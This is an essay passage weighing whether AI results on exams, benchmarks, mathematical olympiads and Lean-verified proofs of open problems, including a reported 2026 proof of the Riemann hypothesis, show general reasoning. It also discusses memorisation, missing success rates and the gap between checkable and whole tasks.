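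The bar exam was apparently new, so copied answers probably don't explain the score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score still doesn't show general reasoning, because memorisation is a matter of degree. A model that has read thousands of bar questions can get by with shallower reasoning than a person who has studied a few hundred. This is a serious objection to tests made of standard questions, but it weakens as the questions become less standard.

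### Do benchmarks measure reasoning?

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring, and many are less carefully designed than the bar exam. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, but didn't define it clearly, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without those tests, readers could mistake a chance difference between two models' scores for a difference in reasoning ability.

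The scoring method can also change what a mathematics test measures. The AIME requires only a whole number as an answer, so a model can score well even if its reasoning is wrong. Within hours of the release of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad problems, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave all six to leading models. These problems require full proofs, and human judges marked the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%, although such models were doing well on competitions that require only a final answer. In early 2025, a high score for final answers was poor evidence that a model could write a proof.

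Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed its J-space to answer two-step questions, but its multiple-choice scores stayed close to normal without it, so those scores can't have depended much on two-step inference.

### The mathematical olympiads

The gap between answers and proofs closed quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems, three in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and judges mark them. In 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems within the time limit, reading the problems and writing their proofs in English. AFP reported in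 July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at that year's olympiad. According to NDTV, only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

Olympiad proofs are much better evidence for the second claim than the bar exam was, because the problems are new each year and a proof shows the steps. But olympiad problems are a particular kind of task. The organisers already know a solution, a talented teenager can find one in about an hour and a half, and it usually needs no advanced theory. Thousands of older olympiad problems are online with solutions, so a sceptic could still say that a model had learned the standard tricks for such problems.

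In 2024 people handled the English and machines did the mathematics, but by 2025 one model did both. That made the models more useful, but we can't tell from a good proof in English whether the same ability produced both the proof and the English.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

If a theorem has no known proof, a model's training text can't contain one. By the autumn of 2026, AI had produced hundreds of proofs of such theorems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of this run to the unit distance problem in May. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, and in October OpenAI published a large collection of results at once.

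The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It is about the zeta function, which connects all the whole numbers with the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The two sides are equal because every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so multiplying out the product gives each $1/n^s$ once. Both formulas work when the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of $s$. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½:

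$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it, and no comments. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

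Lean checked each step of the proof, so nobody had to referee its 17 million lines by hand, which would have been impossible in a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks. Every file compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Programs written independently of Lean's own checker also accepted the proof, one of them in under four minutes. Because a correct proof could still prove the wrong statement, volunteers used two separate tools to compare the theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

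### Results that experts did not expect

Most mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model could at least have learned from text which answer to aim for. Some of OpenAI's results went against what experts believed. The discrete Fourier transform breaks a signal of $n$ samples, such as a snatch of recorded sound, into waves:

$$X_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_j\, e^{-2\pi i jk/n}$$

Here $x_j$ is a sample and $X_k$ is the strength of one wave. Calculating every $X_k$ directly takes about $n^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform, published by James Cooley and John Tukey in 1965, reuses partial results and takes about $n \log n$. For a million samples, that cuts a trillion operations to about 20 million.

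*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, which included algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps. The multiplication result surprised David Harvey, a mathematician who works on such algorithms. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) explains that specialists widely believed $n \log n$ was the best possible bound, whereas most of the other results in the collection were already thought to be true.

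On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in the standard theoretical model, a circuit in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The smallest possible number of steps is essentially

$$n\sqrt{\log n}$$

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) outlines where the square root comes from. The argument for the upper bound starts with a simpler transform, which for $2^k$ samples is a product of $k$ operations that can be done in any order. When the circuit processes many signals together, a polynomial can predict nearly all the results, and its degree grows only like $\sqrt{k}$. Since $k$ is the logarithm of the number of samples, $n$, this gives $\sqrt{\log n}$. The circuit then corrects the few wrong predictions, whose positions are known in advance.

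The lower bound means that no circuit of this kind can do better. Earlier proofs of such limits applied only to restricted circuits, such as those without large constants. OpenAI formalised both bounds in Lean. A blogger rebuilt the proof on a home computer within a day and confirmed that Lean rejected a deliberately false version of the theorem. The practical gain is small. For a million samples, the square root of the logarithm is about 4.5, compared with 20 for the logarithm itself, and the circuit model does not count data movement.

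The same release included a result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^\omega$ steps, and computer scientists had been trying to find the smallest possible $\omega$ since the late 1960s. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the answer was 2. He had expected that proving $\omega$ is greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the central problem of theoretical computer science.

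### What people contributed

The models deserve more credit in some cases than in others. For the Riemann hypothesis, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Sergei Stepanov's older method proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the full-scale setting that resembled it. By his account, Claude then went far ahead of him. Its decisive suggestion was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of symmetric functions to another. For a sum over primes of length $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt{X}$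 links.

Maier notes that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he can't have supplied all of it. He did supply a direction, and he had earlier AI results to build on. According to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude attempted the hypothesis in August and failed, but raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October an AI model had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros lie within a fixed distance of the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof.

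Other results involved far less guidance. OpenAI reported that most of its October proofs came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, relates. A person without mathematical training can also get a proof, given enough patience. Abramov (2026), in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*, describes a month of prompting by a programmer who calls himself a "math noob". He asked Claude to choose an open problem about surreal numbers, a system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. The conjecture says that if $ab = cd$ for the whole numbers of this system, there are $e, f, g, h$ with

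$$a = ef,\quad b = gh,\quad c = eg,\quad d = fh$$

This is easy with ordinary whole numbers. For 4 × 15 = 6 × 10, for example, the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 5 work. John Conway had posed the general version about 50 years earlier, and Abramov obtained a Lean proof of it. Abramov contributed persistence and judgement about how to organise the work, but he could not have contributed the mathematics.

### Recitation and recombination

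A model that only repeated text could not produce a new proof, so new proofs by models refute the simplest version of the view that models imitate reasoning. Aaronson (2026) makes this point ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The surprising results are especially hard to explain as imitation, because a model that favoured the most common opinion in its training text would have concluded that $n \log n$ was optimal for multiplication and that $\omega$ was 2.

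The argument requires that the proof was absent from everything the model was trained on or given. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours, which OpenAI denied, about the origins of its Navier–Stokes proof. Alessandro Masullo had also been writing a long proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, but according to Mowshowitz it takes a different route and is far from finished. Most of the other results don't raise this question, because it is implausible that hundreds of unpublished proofs were available for a model to copy.

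A weaker version of the imitation view may still be right, namely that models recombine known techniques and each step of a new proof resembles a step in some older one. There is evidence that borrowed ideas matter a great deal. In the autumn of 2026, an unreleased Claude model found faster algorithms for several problems that many computer scientists had believed could not be sped up, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Years earlier, two researchers had sketched the same approach in unpublished notes but had tried it on the wrong examples. Two public versions of Claude found the key refutation in less than half an hour when given those notes and two published papers. Without the notes, neither found it in three attempts.

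So a single idea from people could decide whether those models succeeded. But the unreleased model did find the approach, and mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they have learned. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which techniques to combine. If someone still wants to call this pattern matching, then pattern matching is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the process reasoning.

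The OpenAI proofs also contain unfamiliar constructions. One of the proofs, which has a Lean certificate, is of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than known methods do. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards this result for years, told Aaronson that the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre code, unlike the ones people in her field use. It is therefore hard to describe the proof as a combination of familiar techniques.

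### Successes without a success rate

An exam score is the share of a preselected set of questions that a model answers correctly, whereas a list of proved theorems leaves out the failed attempts. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, then 5,000 attempts will produce at least one proof 99% of the time, and a program like Lean can separate it from the failures. OpenAI's statement about single prompts makes repeated attempts less likely as a general explanation, but it doesn't include the number of prompts that produced no proof. The solved problems might also be ones that happened to suit the company's models.

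The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly addresses this objection because people had named the problem in advance as a test. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that before this proof one could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. But it is only one theorem, and by Alpöge's own timeline the work took about six weeks. The proof shows that a model with expert guidance can solve problems at the hardest level of mathematics, but not how reliably it can do so.

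Not all the October results have been checked in Lean either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues the October results in theoretical computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results could have issues. For the unformalised results, even the first claim in the chain, that the result is accurate, still depends on checking by human readers.

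### From proofs to other work

The last two claims, about skills outside the test and general reasoning, are much harder to support with theorems. A program can check a proof against an exact standard, which makes it possible to train models by reward, retry after a failure, and discard every wrong attempt. Much ordinary work has no such standard. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to anything that people can definitely test, which would include a good deal of AI research but exclude much of wedding planning.

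In software, a model can do much better on the checkable part of a job than on the whole job. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of it ready to use as it was, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are out of date, but the study is still a reason not to treat a score on the checkable part as a score on the whole.

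The new proofs show a similar gap. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. Its definitions were scattered and its citations were often irrelevant. Lean had checked the logic, but there was no comparable check on the explanation. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Its logic is certain, but as Maier observes, nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end.

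Models may still be able to explain mathematics. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra for the main properties of one construction, and it gathered them from all over the paper. Harvey relied on long discussions with Claude to understand the multiplication algorithm. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also promises better exposition and citations in later releases. The poor writing may therefore reflect what the company asked its model to produce. Still, a model correctly proved a result that specialists had failed to prove, and wrote it up worse than most of them would have, which is awkward for the view that mathematical ability follows from skill with language.

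### What the proofs leave open about language

These results are entirely in text, so they are language tasks in the format sense, as every proof is. In the source sense, they show that a model can go beyond the text it learned from, but not that it could have produced them without that text. The Riemann proof uses ideas from across number theory, most of which Claude presumably learned by reading.

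We learn less from the proofs about the medium sense. Alpöge's published proof is in Lean, but Claude may have worked in English and translated the result, or done much of the work in vectors that never became words.

The mechanism sense requires evidence from inside the model, which researchers have so far collected mainly from short problems. Lean would make a harder test practical. Researchers could take a model with public weights, set the neurons most important for grammar to zero, and ask it to prove a few hundred theorems in Lean. Lean's checker would count the valid proofs, regardless of how bad the model's English had become.
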